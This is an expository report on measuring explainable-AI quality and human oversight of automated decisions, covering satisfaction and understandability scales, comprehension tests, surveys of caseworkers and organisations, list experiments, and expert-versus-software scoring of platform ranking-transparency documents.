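Experts are poor judges of whether ordinary people will understand an item, so the next step is to pilot the items with laypeople. Rossberg and colleagues held two focus groups with five laypeople in total and then asked 89 people to comment on each item. The most common complaint was that items were too long and used difficult words. For the refusal letter, a regulator could ask a dozen claimants to put each item into their own words. If several think that "the reasons for the decision" means the reasons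 they gave when they applied, the item needs rewriting.

Factor analysis shows which survey items people tend to answer alike. Suppose claimants who agree with one item about clarity tend to agree with the others, but their answers about fairness vary separately. The analysis will then find two groups of items, called factors, and the researcher should report a score for each. Rossberg and colleagues had 1,440 people each rate three of nine features, such as debt and credit score. They looked for factors in half the sample and checked the result in the other half, because patterns in a single dataset can arise by chance. A two-factor model fitted the second half well on most measures, while a one-factor model fitted much worse.

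### What Cronbach's alpha shows

The usual reliability statistic for a scale is Cronbach's alpha:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − Σsᵢ² / sₜ²)

Here k is the number of items, sᵢ² is the variance of the answers to one item, and sₜ² is the variance of the total score. When people who score high on one item also score high on the others, the total varies much more than the separate items do, and alpha approaches 1. For example, if eight items each have a variance of 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.43, the total has a variance of about 32 and alpha is 8/7 × (1 − 8/32) = 0.86. Researchers often treat 0.7 as the minimum acceptable value.

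A high alpha shows that answers to the items are correlated, so the total is not mostly noise from individual items. It doesn't show that the items measure only one thing. Suppose four items about clarity correlate at 0.8 with each other, four items about fairness do too, and each clarity item correlates at only 0.2 with each fairness item. These are clearly two separate opinions, yet alpha for all eight items is 0.87.

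Alpha also rises with the number of items. Eighteen items with the same correlations of 0.43 would have an alpha of 0.93, although they are no more closely related than the original eight. Near-duplicates such as "The letter was clear" and "I found the letter clear" raise it further while adding almost no information. Alpha also doesn't measure whether respondents are right. If every claimant confidently misunderstands the letter, their answers will still be very consistent.

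Stability over time needs a separate test. Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues (2024), in *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality*, had 35 students complete their scale twice, four weeks apart, and found a correlation of 0.76 between the two scores. ("XAI" is short for explainable AI.) The last step is to compare the scale with other measures. These should include a test of understanding if satisfaction scores will be interpreted as evidence of understanding. The validation studies by Hoffman, Wijekoon, Rossberg and their colleagues did not include such a test.

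### The main instruments

The table below covers these three scales and two other instruments. Andreas Holzinger and colleagues published the System Causability Scale in 2020, modelling it on a well-known usability questionnaire. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (Rasel, Amlan and colleagues, 2025) presents the fairness questionnaire, which was written for use in Bangladesh.

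| Instrument | What people rate | Items | Sample item | Who has tested it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation Satisfaction Scale | One explanation | 8 | "This explanation of how the software works seems complete" | 35 expert raters and 8 volunteers |
| System Causability Scale | The explanations a system gives | 10 | "I understood the explanations within the context of my work" | A small medical pilot |
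| XEQ Scale | A whole exchange with a system that explains itself | 18 | "The experience provided answers to all of my explanation needs" | 13 experts and 238 participants |
| Feature Understandability Scale | One input to a prediction | 8 for numbers, 9 for categories | "I know what this feature measures" | 6 experts, 5 people in focus groups, 89 in a pilot and 1,440 raters |
| Perceived fairness questionnaire | Five everyday scenarios | Several per scenario | "Do you think this pricing is fair overall?" | A pilot with 8 to 10 people |

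The Explanation Satisfaction Scale is short, easy to adapt and widely used, but the original evidence for it is thin. Hoffman and colleagues report an alpha of 0.86 alongside experts' ratings of the items, but do not say whose answers it describes. They then asked eight volunteers to rate good and bad explanations of things like cruise control, and the good ones averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00. The published scale has eight items worth at most 5 points each, so its maximum score is 40. The volunteers must therefore have used a different version, perhaps the original nine items. The bad explanations were sparse and included irrelevant details and some false statements, so it is impossible to tell which of these faults the volunteers noticed.

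Hoffman and colleagues call this a test of discriminant validity, and so do Wijekoon and colleagues. Their usage differs from the sense introduced earlier, that a scale does not pick up something other than its construct. Showing that scores differ between groups that ought to differ is usually called known-groups validity.

The System Causability Scale suits interactive software better than letters. One of its items, "I could change the level of detail on demand", makes little sense for a printed letter. Wijekoon and colleagues note that the scale has been validated only in one small pilot in medicine.

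XEQ has better evidence, some of it from a setting close to the cleaner's. One hundred of its participants played welfare applicants. They all lived in social or affordable rented housing, and were out of paid work, worked part-time or were about to start a job. The other 138 were students who tried a chatbot that recommends courses. Each participant saw either a good set of explanations or a deliberately poor one. The good sets averaged 71 out of 90 and the poor ones 58.

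That is a clear difference between groups, but the scale was much less informative about individuals. When Wijekoon and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which version each person had seen from their answers, it was right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A regulator could therefore use XEQ to compare two designs, but not to decide whether a particular claimant got a good explanation.

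The four XEQ sub-scores, for learning, utility, fulfilment and engagement, should also be read with caution. The exploratory analysis found one dominant factor. Wijekoon and colleagues report how strongly each item relates to its own heading, but not whether four factors fit better than one, a comparison Rossberg and colleagues made for their scale. The average item got a favourable rating from 88% of the experts, just under the target of 90%, and only four of the 18 items were considered relevant by all 13 experts.

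The Feature Understandability Scale has the strongest statistical evidence of the five, but some of its items don't measure understanding. Three of them ask whether the feature is important for the outcome, whether it should be used to predict the outcome, and whether its influence is fair. When a focus group suggested asking about fairness, Rossberg and colleagues decided that this was unrelated to understanding, yet the final scale includes a fairness item. Someone who knows exactly how a lender uses her postcode, but objects to it, would get a low score on these three items. Rossberg and colleagues keep them separate from the items on what the feature means, so a regulator could report only the items on meaning.

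Even the survey items on meaning can produce misleading answers. The cleaner would probably agree strongly that she knows what "monthly income" measures, because she has no reason to suspect that the agency's software counts a rolling month, which can include two paydays.

The fairness questionnaire is at a much earlier stage. Rasel and colleagues were still collecting data when they published it, and they give no figures on reliability or factors. In one scenario, two friends book the same ride and see fares of 320 and 250 taka. Respondents say whether this is fair, then choose reasons why it is unfair from a list whose last option is "I think this is fair". Before seeing any scenario, they also say whether they have heard of algorithmic bias. The list of reasons and the earlier question could both push people towards calling things unfair. The scenarios are concrete and easy to imagine,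 so a regulator could borrow the approach but rewrite the questions.

### A scale under the wrong name

In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, Sunny (2025) had 15 people play a loan-approval game with different kinds of explanation. The paper's appendix attributes the explainability questions to "the COP-12 framework" of Meike Nauta and colleagues, presumably meaning the Co-12 properties in their *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022). Co-12 is a list of twelve properties that an explanation should have, such as correctness, completeness and compactness, not a questionnaire. The review that introduced it focuses on ways to evaluate explanations without asking users.

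The seven items in the appendix match the first seven of the eight items in the Explanation Satisfaction Scale almost word for word. The most noticeable change is in the first item, where "I know" replaces "I understand".

The error in the reference matters because a reader who trusts the label would think that Sunny had measured correctness. Nauta and colleagues define correctness as how truthfully an explanation describes what the model does, and they separate it from coherence, which is how well the explanation fits what the user already believes. None of the seven items measures correctness, and no respondent could judge it without access to the model. The closest item asks whether the explanation shows how accurate the software is, not whether the explanation itself is true to the model.

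The scores are hard to interpret for other reasons too. With 15 people in four groups, at least one group had no more than three members. The main text describes a five-point scale and the appendix a seven-point one. The group that got no explanation still rated explainability 2.81 out of 5 on average, and it is unclear what they were rating. Sunny does print the items in full, and nobody could have noticed the mismatch without them. Anyone reusing a scale should compare its items with the original source, and anyone publishing survey results should include the exact wording.

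### Felt and tested understanding

People can be satisfied by an explanation that contains no information. In a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues, someone asked to go ahead of people waiting to use a photocopier. When the person had five pages to copy and gave no reason, 60% agreed. When the person added "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing, 93% agreed, about the same as for a real reason. With 20 pages, the empty reason worked no better than none, so people do seem to examine reasons when more is at stake.

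Malin Eiband and colleagues tested the same idea with software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). Thirty people used a prototype that recommended meals and gave a real explanation, an empty one or none. In a claims decision, an empty explanation might be "We refused your claim because it did not meet our criteria." People who got empty explanations reported about as much trust as those who got real ones. Ten people per group is too few to establish that the two are equally effective, but the result gives reason to doubt that ratings alone are enough to judge explanations.

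People also overestimate how well they understand things in general. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. In their research, people rated their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets lower after trying to write out how each one works. Michael Chromik and colleagues found a similar pattern with explainable AI in 2021, in two studies with 40 and 107 participants. People without technical training studied explanations of individual predictions and formed a picture of how the model worked overall. Their confidence in that picture fell once they had to answer questions about it.

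Tests can mislead as well. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, compared three kinds of evidence about explanations: how well people predicted what the AI would decide (a proxy task), how much they trusted and liked the system, and how well they made real decisions with its help, such as judging the fat content of a meal. Neither the proxy task results nor the ratings predicted how well people made the decisions.

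Ratings can be too low as well as too high, so a regulator cannot correct them by subtracting a few points. In a 2019 study by Mahsan Nourani and colleagues, people who saw explanations that made little sense to them underestimated how accurate the system was.

These experiments all predate the current generation of chatbots, which can write a fluent reason for almost any decision. The size of the gap may have changed, so the older figures should not be used to estimate it. The newer scales do not remove the problem, because Rossberg and colleagues state that theirs reflects people's own perceptions and not objective comprehension. Researchers who need to know what people have understood still have to test them.

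### Adding comprehension questions

A simple test is to describe a new case and ask what the software would do. Hoffman and colleagues suggest such prediction tasks as a quick way to see how someone thinks a system works, and recommend asking for a confidence rating and a short justification as well. Suppose the agency's letter tells the cleaner that the software flagged her claim because it counted £2,000 of pay between 30 March and 29 April, twice what she had declared. The survey could then ask:

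1. Sam earns £1,100 a month and has declared this. His employer paid him on 30 May and 29 June. Would the software flag his claim? (Yes / No / I can't tell)
2. Aisha also earns £1,100 a month and has declared this. Her employer paid her on 28 May and 28 June. Would the software flag her claim? (Yes / No / I can't tell)
3. How sure are you of each answer?
4. What made you choose your answer about Sam?

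Sam's two payments fall within one rolling month, so the software would record £2,200 and flag his claim. Someone who assumes it uses calendar months would answer "no", because one payment is in May and the other in June. Aisha's payments are a full month apart, so the software would count only one. Someone who thinks the software flags everybody would get her case wrong. Both cases differ from the cleaner's own, so respondents cannot get them right by copying a date from the letter.

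People who guess between "yes" and "no" will get both answers right a quarter of the time, so a real survey should use more cases. It can also ask the same questions of a comparison group that has not seen the letter. If that group does just as well, the letter did not help. The comparison also shows how much the questions depend on arithmetic or reading skill, which may vary more between claimants than their understanding of the letter.

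The satisfaction items should come before the test, since answering difficult questions can lower people's ratings. Repeating one item after the test, such as "I understand why the software flagged this claim", shows how much of their initial confidence people keep.

Here are some invented results for 200 claimants:

| | Both predictions right | One or both wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they understood the letter | 48 | 92 | 140 |
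| Did not agree | 22 | 38 | 60 |
| Total | 70 | 130 | 200 |

Only 35% of claimants got both predictions right, and some of those were probably guessing, but a survey with only the satisfaction item would have suggested that 70% understood the letter. The ratings do not help to identify who understood, because 34% of those who felt they did passed the test, compared with 37% of the others. The agency should worry most about the 92 people in the top row who felt sure but got a prediction wrong. They are unlikely to ask for help, and some may accept a refusal they could have overturned.

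Hoffman and colleagues distinguish a measure from the threshold for a good enough result, and point out that thresholds come from policy. A 90% success rate would be worrying for a surgeon who treats carpal tunnel syndrome but miraculous for one who operates on spines. If the agency refuses people money they need for rent, a regulator could reasonably demand that far more than 35% of them understand why.

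Prediction questions also have limits. Buçinca and colleagues' results suggest that someone who predicts the software's output well may still make poor decisions with it. Hoffman and colleagues mention research in which people drew good diagrams of a system without predicting its behaviour any better, and other research in which people controlled a simulated factory well while misunderstanding how it worked. Hoffman and colleagues recommend using more than one kind of question. They also list the option of asking people to find the mistakes in a flawed explanation, which is closer to what the cleaner has to do with a wrong income figure.

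Survey questions should match what each audience needs to do. A claimant deciding whether to appeal needs to recognise a doubtful figure, and a prediction question about paydays is a fair test of whether she knows what to look for. A caseworker needs to recognise wrong flags, and his predictions of what the software will do are weaker evidence that he can. Neither kind of question shows whether the letter describes the software accurately. Checking that requires comparing the two directly.

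### When the respondent's view is the right evidence

If a regulator wants to know whether claimants consider an agency's decisions fair or legitimate, no test can replace asking them. A claimant may understand a letter fully and still feel that it treated her like a cheat. Such feelings also have consequences. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler used surveys in Chicago to argue that people comply with authorities largely because they regard them as legitimate, and that they judge legitimacy by whether the procedures seem fair. Claimants who consider the agency unfair may stop reporting changes in their income, or stop applying for money they are entitled to.

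Surveys should measure the different parts of perceived fairness separately. In a 2023 experiment described by Rasel and colleagues, Mireia Yurrita and colleagues showed 267 people a fictional loan decision. Explanations improved informational fairness, meaning people's sense that they had received enough information. The ability to contest the decision improved procedural fairness, their view of the process itself. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight affected either. Participants could hardly tell from a description whether the reviewer was any good, so a fairness rating is a poor way to measure oversight, and this result doesn't show that oversight is useless.

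The decision also affects the ratings. According to Rasel and colleagues, one study found that people rate an algorithm as fairer when it decides in their favour, even if they have just read that it is biased against certain groups. Another found that the outcome influenced perceived fairness more than the style of explanation did. Suppose 80% of approved claimants and 30% of refused ones call an agency's process fair. If the agency approves half of all claims, the overall figure is 55%. If it starts approving 70%, the figure rises to 65%, although the percentage within each group is unchanged. The survey should therefore report results for approved and refused claimants separately.

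Sampling matters as much in a survey as in a test. Respondents should come from a random selection of recent decisions, because a link on the agency's website will mostly attract people who are angry or comfortable online. The survey should also begin by telling respondents that software flagged their claim, because someone who thinks a caseworker did everything will rate the wrong process.

A good rating would not show that the decisions were fair. Sunny's participants were more accepting of the less accurate of two systems when they could follow or question its reasoning. The agency could probably improve its ratings by sending a warmer letter while still counting two paydays as one month's income. An accurate heading for such a result would be "62% of refused claimants consider the process fair" rather than "Fairness score: 62%".

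## Surveying reviewers and organisations about oversight

Anyone surveying oversight should first work out who is in a position to know the answer to each question. At a benefits agency, for example, caseworkers can report things the manual can't show, such as how often they open a payslip before confirming a flag. Their managers can describe the daily target and the training, and the agency as a body can answer a regulator's letter. All three might honestly answer the same question differently.

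### Who can answer what

Caseworkers know which records they open, how they divide their time and what happened when they last rejected a flag. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) shows how much detail reviewers can supply. In four workshops, people from psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each, which left less than 15 seconds per answer. Afterwards, they described their approaches. They had often tried to check every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating. Other approaches were to concentrate on borderline grades, or on the tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. An organisation's written procedures would not include that last approach, and managers might not know about it.

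Reviewers cannot report the errors they missed. The caseworker who wrongly confirmed the flag on the cleaner believes he was right, unless someone has told him about an appeal. If a survey asks him what share of wrong flags he catches, his answer will leave out the ones he confirmed without realising they were wrong.

A manager knows the target, the staffing and the training budget, but usually knows the reviewers' work only from reports. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* (2026) includes a case study of a hiring manager who was trained to review every candidate's score. In practice he looks first at candidates the software has marked "green" and only glances at "red" ones before rejecting them. His employer's head of recruitment could sincerely say in a survey that staff review all the scores.

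An organisation replying to a regulator can combine logs, contracts and personnel records that no single employee has seen, so its reply could be the best informed of the three. But the organisation also has the most to lose. For example, a British employer that admits nobody meaningfully reviews its rejections has to apply extra legal safeguards. Lawyers will probably edit the reply, so readers should treat it as the organisation's position until someone has checked it.

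### The EDPS checklist

Structured self-assessments are one way to question a manager or an organisation. One example is the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026 for the EU's own institutions, which has about 40 boxes to tick in two sections. The first section applies to any system whose decisions or recommendations may affect people, and covers topics such as governance, training, explanations and appeals. The second applies where operators supervise the system and have the authority to intervene, for instance by disregarding a decision. The benefits agency would complete both sections.

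The second section has the items closest to the caseworker's situation. The task description should explicitly allow operators to override the system, and operators should be able to halt it without risk of reprisal. They should have a maximum quota for each shift and no other tasks while overseeing. The organisation should record and analyse every override. It should also regularly insert simulated anomalies, which are much the same as seeded errors, and measure how accurately and quickly operators respond, provided the anomalies neither harm operators' performance nor affect the public.

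Some of this can be answered from a policy, while the rest needs data from the system in use. Several items need both:

| Subject | Answerable from policy | Needs operating data |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Whether the task description allows overrides | Whether anyone who halted the system suffered for it |
| Workload | Whether a maximum quota exists | How many cases operators handle per shift, and what else they do |
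| Overrides | Whether a rule requires staff to log them | Whether the log is complete, and what the analysis found |
| Anomaly tests | Whether the organisation has scheduled them | How many anomalies operators caught, and how quickly |
| Log sampling | The sampling rate, for example 10% | Whether the samples include both positive and negative outcomes |
| Second reviewer | Which decisions need one | How often the two reviewers disagree |
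| Performance figures | Whether the organisation has defined any | Their values, and whether managers acted on them |

Respondents can answer an item without looking at the right evidence. "All overrides of system decisions are recorded and subject to analysis" describes practice, but a manager could tick it after reading the software's specification. A follow-up such as "How many were there last month, and what did the analysis find?" would make her open the log. The workload item does not limit the size of the quota, so the agency could rename its target of 90 flags a day a "maximum quota" and tick the box.

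The EDPS states that the checklist is meant to support reflection, find gaps and improve oversight, and is not designed as a formal compliance assessment tool. The format suits that purpose because an agency that fills it in privately has little to gain from a false tick and can use an honest blank to see what to fix. If a regulator ranked agencies by the number of ticks, agencies would have a reason to tick falsely, and blanks would be as ambiguous as empty cells in a document score sheet.

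The EDPS also describes the checklist as a way to measure the "maturity" of oversight, which could tempt people to add up the ticks, but a total would give an easily accessible override button as much weight as a programme of anomaly tests. Even the operating data need interpretation. The law firm DLA Piper's commentary *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) also recommends the checklist to companies, but it too warns that a very low override rate is ambiguous.

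### Surveys of executives and public employees

The best-known organisational surveys measure something broader than oversight. In spring 2025, the journal MIT Sloan Management Review and the consultancy BCG surveyed executives about "responsible AI", meaning programmes to keep a company's AI safe, lawful and reliable, and received 1,221 responses from 70 countries and 29 industries. According to BCG, 85% of respondents were implementing such a programme, up from 52% who had one in place in 2022. The share with a fully mature programme rose only from 16% to 25%. BCG concludes that most companies have adopted policies and basic training but neglected harder work such as testing.

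That conclusion is plausible, but the figures are weak evidence for a trend. A company that has only just begun planning could say it is "implementing" a programme without having one "in place", so if the survey questions differed in the same way as the wording in BCG's summary, some of the rise comes from the wording. The definition of maturity may also have changed. BizTechReports' *Latest News & Executive Interviews* carries an announcement of what appears to be the earlier survey by the same two organisations, with a headline saying that a quarter of organisations already had fully mature programmes. If this is the 2022 survey, the share with mature programmes either rose by nine points or did not change, depending on the definition.

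Executives may also misjudge their own programmes. The same BizTechReports page mentions a survey by BCG's GAMMA unit in which 55% of respondents overestimated how mature their programme was. This is a good reason not to rely on a single question about maturity.

In the 2025 survey, 87% of respondents said that someone internal was primarily holding their organisation accountable for its use of AI, and 7.5% named external regulators. This doesn't show that regulators have little influence, because the question was about who was "primarily" holding the organisation accountable. An executive whose board acts only out of fear of a regulator would probably still name the board.

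Data Privacy Brasil's *AI Explainability*, a repost of an article from the same project, reports that 77% of a panel of 30 invited experts, or about 23 people, disagreed with the statement "Effective human oversight reduces the need for explainability in AI systems." This figure is easy to mistake for a result from the survey of 1,221 executives. The experts' arguments are more useful than the percentage. Several said that a reviewer who cannot see why the system reached its conclusion can only rubber-stamp it.

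Surveys of people who do the work can give a very different picture from surveys of those in charge. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) reports a March 2025 survey of 3,362 public employees in ten countries, 63% of them in frontline roles. In the seven EU countries covered, 65% of respondents had used generative AI (tools such as ChatGPT) at work, but only 19% said their organisation had adopted AI. A regulator that asked only organisations which AI they had adopted would miss much of this use, including any use of chatbots to draft decision letters.

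The survey covers the use of AI but not whether staff check its outputs. It included a question about decision-support software, which 25% of British and 26% of EU respondents had used. However, the definition printed in the paper begins "Systems that directly support medical decision-making". A benefits caseworker who read this might well answer "no", even if software flags every claim he sees. Only 19% of respondents in social welfare and housing reported using such software, and it is hard to tell whether the wording lowered that figure.

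The sample used by Esnaashari and colleagues also has limits. They recruited through Prolific, an online panel that pays people to answer questionnaires, and point out that its members may be unusually comfortable with technology. They did not weight the answers to match the public workforce, and they used English in every country. The record-keeping survey by Chappidi and colleagues used the same panel and started from 400 people with experience in software development, so it provides little evidence about caseworkers. Surveying reviewers requires a list to sample from, which usually only their employers have.

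### When a regulator sends the questions

A regulator can put the same questions to many organisations, compare the answers, and use unusual answers to decide where to inspect. The main difficulty is that organisations may misclassify their own systems. For *Recruitment rewired* (2026), the ICO gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Participation was voluntary, and the exercise was not an audit. Most employers thought their recruitment tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and selected candidates by hand. The evidence indicated that in practice the tools were making solely automated decisions, particularly when they gave candidates low scores.

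It is better to ask every employer what happens to a low-scoring candidate, and let the regulator decide how to classify the decision under the law. If the questionnaire had begun with "Do you make solely automated decisions? If not, go to question 20," most of these employers would have wrongly answered no and skipped the questions about safeguards, and the regulator would have concluded that few of them needed any. ICO's *Key findings* shows that employers who didn't think they were making automated decisions had also not put in place the protections the law requires for them.

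The answers may also depend on who is asking. Employees may admit something to a company running a survey that their employer would not put in a letter to a regulator. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely. However, Zinc has a product to sell, and the two groups of respondents are not comparable.

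Europe's data protection authorities will soon face these problems together. On 11 November 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, chose automated decisions in recruitment as the subject of its next coordinated action, which will start during 2027. The action will focus on employers' use of software to screen candidates, and on the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and the related right of access. Authorities join voluntarily.

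This will be the sixth such action. The EDPB lists earlier ones on cloud services in the public sector, data protection officers and the right of access. National authorities carry out the action in their own countries, and the Board then combines and analyses the results, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *EDPB to probe into GDPR transparency and information obligations*. Authorities have used a common questionnaire in earlier actions. The announcement for 2027 does not mention one, but it would be an obvious choice.

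Answers to identical questions are not fully comparable if authorities collect them in different ways. According to Mondaq's *Transparency Back In The Spotlight* (2026), the 25 authorities in the 2026 action would contact organisations through either enforcement actions or fact-finding exercises. An employer that faces a possible fine will answer more guardedly than one helping with research. Employers in a country whose authority investigates could look better than those in a country whose authority only gathers facts, because they were more careful about what they admitted. Any report of the combined results should at least present enforcement and fact-finding responses separately.

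Organisations can only describe the oversight they plan for systems they have not yet introduced. Mondaq's *AEPD Warns On Use Of AI In Recruitment* describes a company that planned to use a tool to rank job applicants and told Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, that a human would always make the final decision. The AEPD issued a preventive warning, noting that this person must be able to assess the score critically and reach an independent conclusion. Because the tool was not yet in use, there were no logs to check the company's answer against. A questionnaire should record whether each system is already in use, and the regulator should follow up on those that aren't.

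### Why the answers mislead

People tend to give survey answers that make them look good, which is called social desirability bias. Esnaashari and colleagues suspect it in their results on official guidance, where 8% of British respondents said they knew of the UK government's framework for generative AI, but so did 9% of American respondents. Some of the Americans probably ticked a title that sounded familiar. Adding an invented guideline to the list would help check for this. If 7% of respondents said they had heard of it, the 8% figure would not be a reliable measure of awareness.

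Surveys of reviewers usually rely on anonymity to encourage candid answers. It helps to have an outside body collect the answers and to withhold results for groups smaller than about ten, because in an office of four caseworkers everyone can guess who complained about the target. An organisation cannot answer its regulator anonymously, so the regulator can instead announce random checks of the records behind the replies.

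Single-informant error occurs when one person answers for a whole organisation and is wrong, or right only about their own part of it. The informant's position may bias the answer in a predictable direction. In the survey by Esnaashari and colleagues, 73% of supervisors were optimistic about AI in their field, compared with 60% of other staff. The remedy is to ask several people in different roles, each only about things they can observe. Suppose the agency's operations manager estimates that caseworkers open the payslips for eight flags in ten, while the caseworkers' own answers average three in ten. Reporting the midpoint of 5.5 would hide the most useful finding, that the manager does not know how the reviews work.

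Non-response matters when the people who don't answer differ from those who do. Caseworkers who are furthest behind on their target have the least time for a questionnaire, so a survey about workload will tend to miss the worst cases. Suppose a regulator writes to 200 agencies and 120 reply, of which 90 log every override. That is 75% of the replies, but the true figure for all 200 agencies could be anywhere from 45%, if none of the 80 that didn't reply keeps such a log, to 85%, if all of them do.

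Reminders and a shorter form will narrow this range. A more reliable method is to pick a random sample of the agencies that did not respond and follow up with them until they answer. If the regulator reaches all 20 agencies in such a sample and eight of them log overrides, it can estimate that 32 of the 80 do. The overall figure is then (90 + 32) / 200, or 61%. This is still a rough estimate because the sample is small, but it is much better than 75%.

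Common-method bias occurs when someone rates two things in the same questionnaire and their mood or habits make the ratings rise and fall together. Suppose caseworkers rate how much time they have and how well they catch wrong flags, and the two are in fact unrelated. If general contentment with the job accounts for 30% of the variation in each rating, the ratings will still have a correlation of 0.3, and a researcher might conclude that more time improves reviews.

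The same problem may affect the claim in BCG's article that leaders in responsible AI are twice as likely as other companies to gain business benefits from it. If the same executives reported both their progress and their benefits, some of the difference could come from optimistic executives rating both highly. The best remedy is to take one of the two measures from another source. For example, the agency could compare caseworkers' ratings of their time with the share of seeded errors they catch. Where that is impossible, asking the two sets of questions a few weeks apart should reduce the effect of temporary moods, but not of lasting optimism.

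### Asking about the last ten cases

The question "Is there meaningful human oversight?" requires respondents to draw a legal conclusion. They can truthfully answer "yes" under very different arrangements, as they can to "Do humans review automated decisions?" Almost all of them also know which answer their employer would prefer, and a "no" doesn't tell the agency what to fix.

Questions about recent behaviour are harder to answer with a stock phrase. A survey of the agency's caseworkers might start, "Please think about the last ten flags you dealt with. You may look them up."

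1. For how many did you open the payslips or payroll records?
2. For how many did you spend less than one minute on the review?
3. For how many did you suspect that the flag was wrong?
4. How many of those you suspected did you reject?
5. If you confirmed any that you suspected, why? (Not enough time / could not find the information / expected my manager to object / checked and found the flag was right / another reason)

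The first two questions are about effort, and the next two separate noticing a problem from acting on it. If caseworkers suspect nothing, the agency may need to show them the pay dates. If they suspect two flags in ten but reject none, the agency probably has a problem with authority or workload, and the fifth answer should help to tell which. The answers don't establish whether the caseworkers suspected the right flags.

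Asking caseworkers about their last ten flags stops them from choosing the ones they remember best, which are likely to be unusual. At five minutes per flag, ten flags cover only about 50 minutes, so caseworkers should remember them fairly well. But everyone who answers at nine in the morning will describe the previous afternoon, so the survey should reach caseworkers at randomly chosen times. Fifty caseworkers would describe 500 flags in total, though these give less information than 500 independent flags because each person's habits affect all ten of their answers.

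The other respondents need different questions. A team leader can report how many of the last ten confirmed flags she rechecked were wrong. The agency can report how many flags caseworkers handled in March, how many they rejected, and which log the figures come from. "We do not record this" should be an option, because otherwise some agencies will guess. Where the software logs which records a caseworker opens, the researcher can compare the answers to question 1 with the log, at least for the group as a whole. If caseworkers report opening the payslips for seven flags in ten and the log shows three, their other answers are probably too favourable as well.

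### A list experiment

Some behaviour is too embarrassing or risky to admit even in a well-worded anonymous survey. A caseworker could lose his job for confirming a flag without reading the claimant's records. Researchers can use a list experiment to estimate how many people have done such a thing without asking anyone to admit it.

The researcher randomly divides the caseworkers into two groups. The control group sees four harmless statements:

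- In the past month, I have worked through a lunch break.
- In the past month, I have phoned an employer about a payslip.
- In the past month, I have asked a colleague about a difficult flag.
- In the past month, I have attended a training session.

Each person reports only how many of the statements are true, not which ones. The treatment group sees the same four and a fifth: "In the past month, I have confirmed a flag without reading the claimant's records." Suppose the control group reports an average of 1.8 true statements and the treatment group 2.2. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so the fifth statement should account for the difference:

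2.2 − 1.8 = 0.4

About 40% of caseworkers have therefore confirmed at least one flag without reading the records. The share of flags confirmed this way may differ, because someone who did it once in a month counts the same as someone who does it all day.

The estimate depends on two further assumptions, which Graeme Blair and Kosuke Imai set out in *Statistical Analysis of List Experiments* (2012). Adding the sensitive statement must not change how people count the others, and people must count the sensitive statement truthfully. The first assumption fails if the fifth statement makes caseworkers suspicious and they start to understate everything. The second is doubtful for anyone to whom all five statements apply, because answering "five" reveals that the sensitive one does. Someone for whom only the sensitive statement is true may also worry that "one" looks incriminating. Researchers should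 therefore choose harmless statements so that few people would count all or none of them, and can check this in a pilot.

The protection costs a great deal of precision, because the harmless statements add variation that has nothing to do with the question. Suppose there are 200 caseworkers in each group and the counts have a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of the difference is

√(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.10

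so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 20% to 60%. If the researcher had instead asked all 400 people directly and 40% had admitted it, the standard error would be √(0.4 × 0.6 / 400), or about 0.024, and the interval would run from 35% to 45%. Matching that precision with a list experiment would take nearly 17 times as many people, or about 6,700 caseworkers.

A direct question can give a precise but wrong estimate. If only 15% of respondents admit the behaviour when asked directly, a list estimate with an interval of 20% to 60% is imprecise but still suggests that many people are hiding the behaviour. Researchers can check for this by asking the control group the direct question after it has answered the list.

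List experiments are therefore practical for a national survey of caseworkers but not for one small agency. With 30 people in each group, the same results would give an interval from below zero to about 90%. An agency of that size would learn more by asking caseworkers anonymous questions about the last ten cases and checking the answers against its logs.

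## Comparing experts, lay readers and software on the same documents

A regulator can use lawyers, members of the public or software to score a document. Their scores for the same document may differ, and the differences help to show what each score measures. Sovrano, Lognoul and Bacchelli (2024), in *An Empirical Study on Compliance with Ranking Transparency*, compared all three on documents in which six platforms explain how they rank search results. The study's language models date from 2023 and are now obsolete, so it is more useful as an example of a method than as evidence about current software.

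### Six platforms and a checklist

The EU's Platform-to-Business (P2B) Regulation protects businesses that depend on platforms, such as a hotel that finds guests through Booking. Article 5 requires platforms to describe, in plain language, the main factors that determine ranking and why those factors matter more than others. Platforms must also explain whether payment can improve a business's position, but they need not disclose their algorithms. The European Commission has published guidelines on these duties. Sovrano and colleagues drew up a checklist from the law, and three legal experts and several programs applied it to the platforms' documents.

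The checklist may soon lose its legal basis, because a pending bill would repeal the P2B Regulation, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. On 7 October 2026, the legislative tracker BILL listed the bill as still under negotiation between the EU institutions, with some of the regulation's provisions due to remain in force temporarily.

The amount of text varied greatly between platforms. Each total below is the number of documents multiplied by their average length, and the reading times assume 240 words a minute.

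| Platform | Documents | Average words | Total words | Time to read everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 5 | 434 | 2,200 | 9 minutes |
| Booking | 7 | 579 | 4,100 | 17 minutes |
| Tripadvisor | 10 | 1,654 | 16,500 | 69 minutes |
| Yahoo | 3 | 174 | 500 | 2 minutes |
| Bing | 16 | 964 | 15,400 | 64 minutes |
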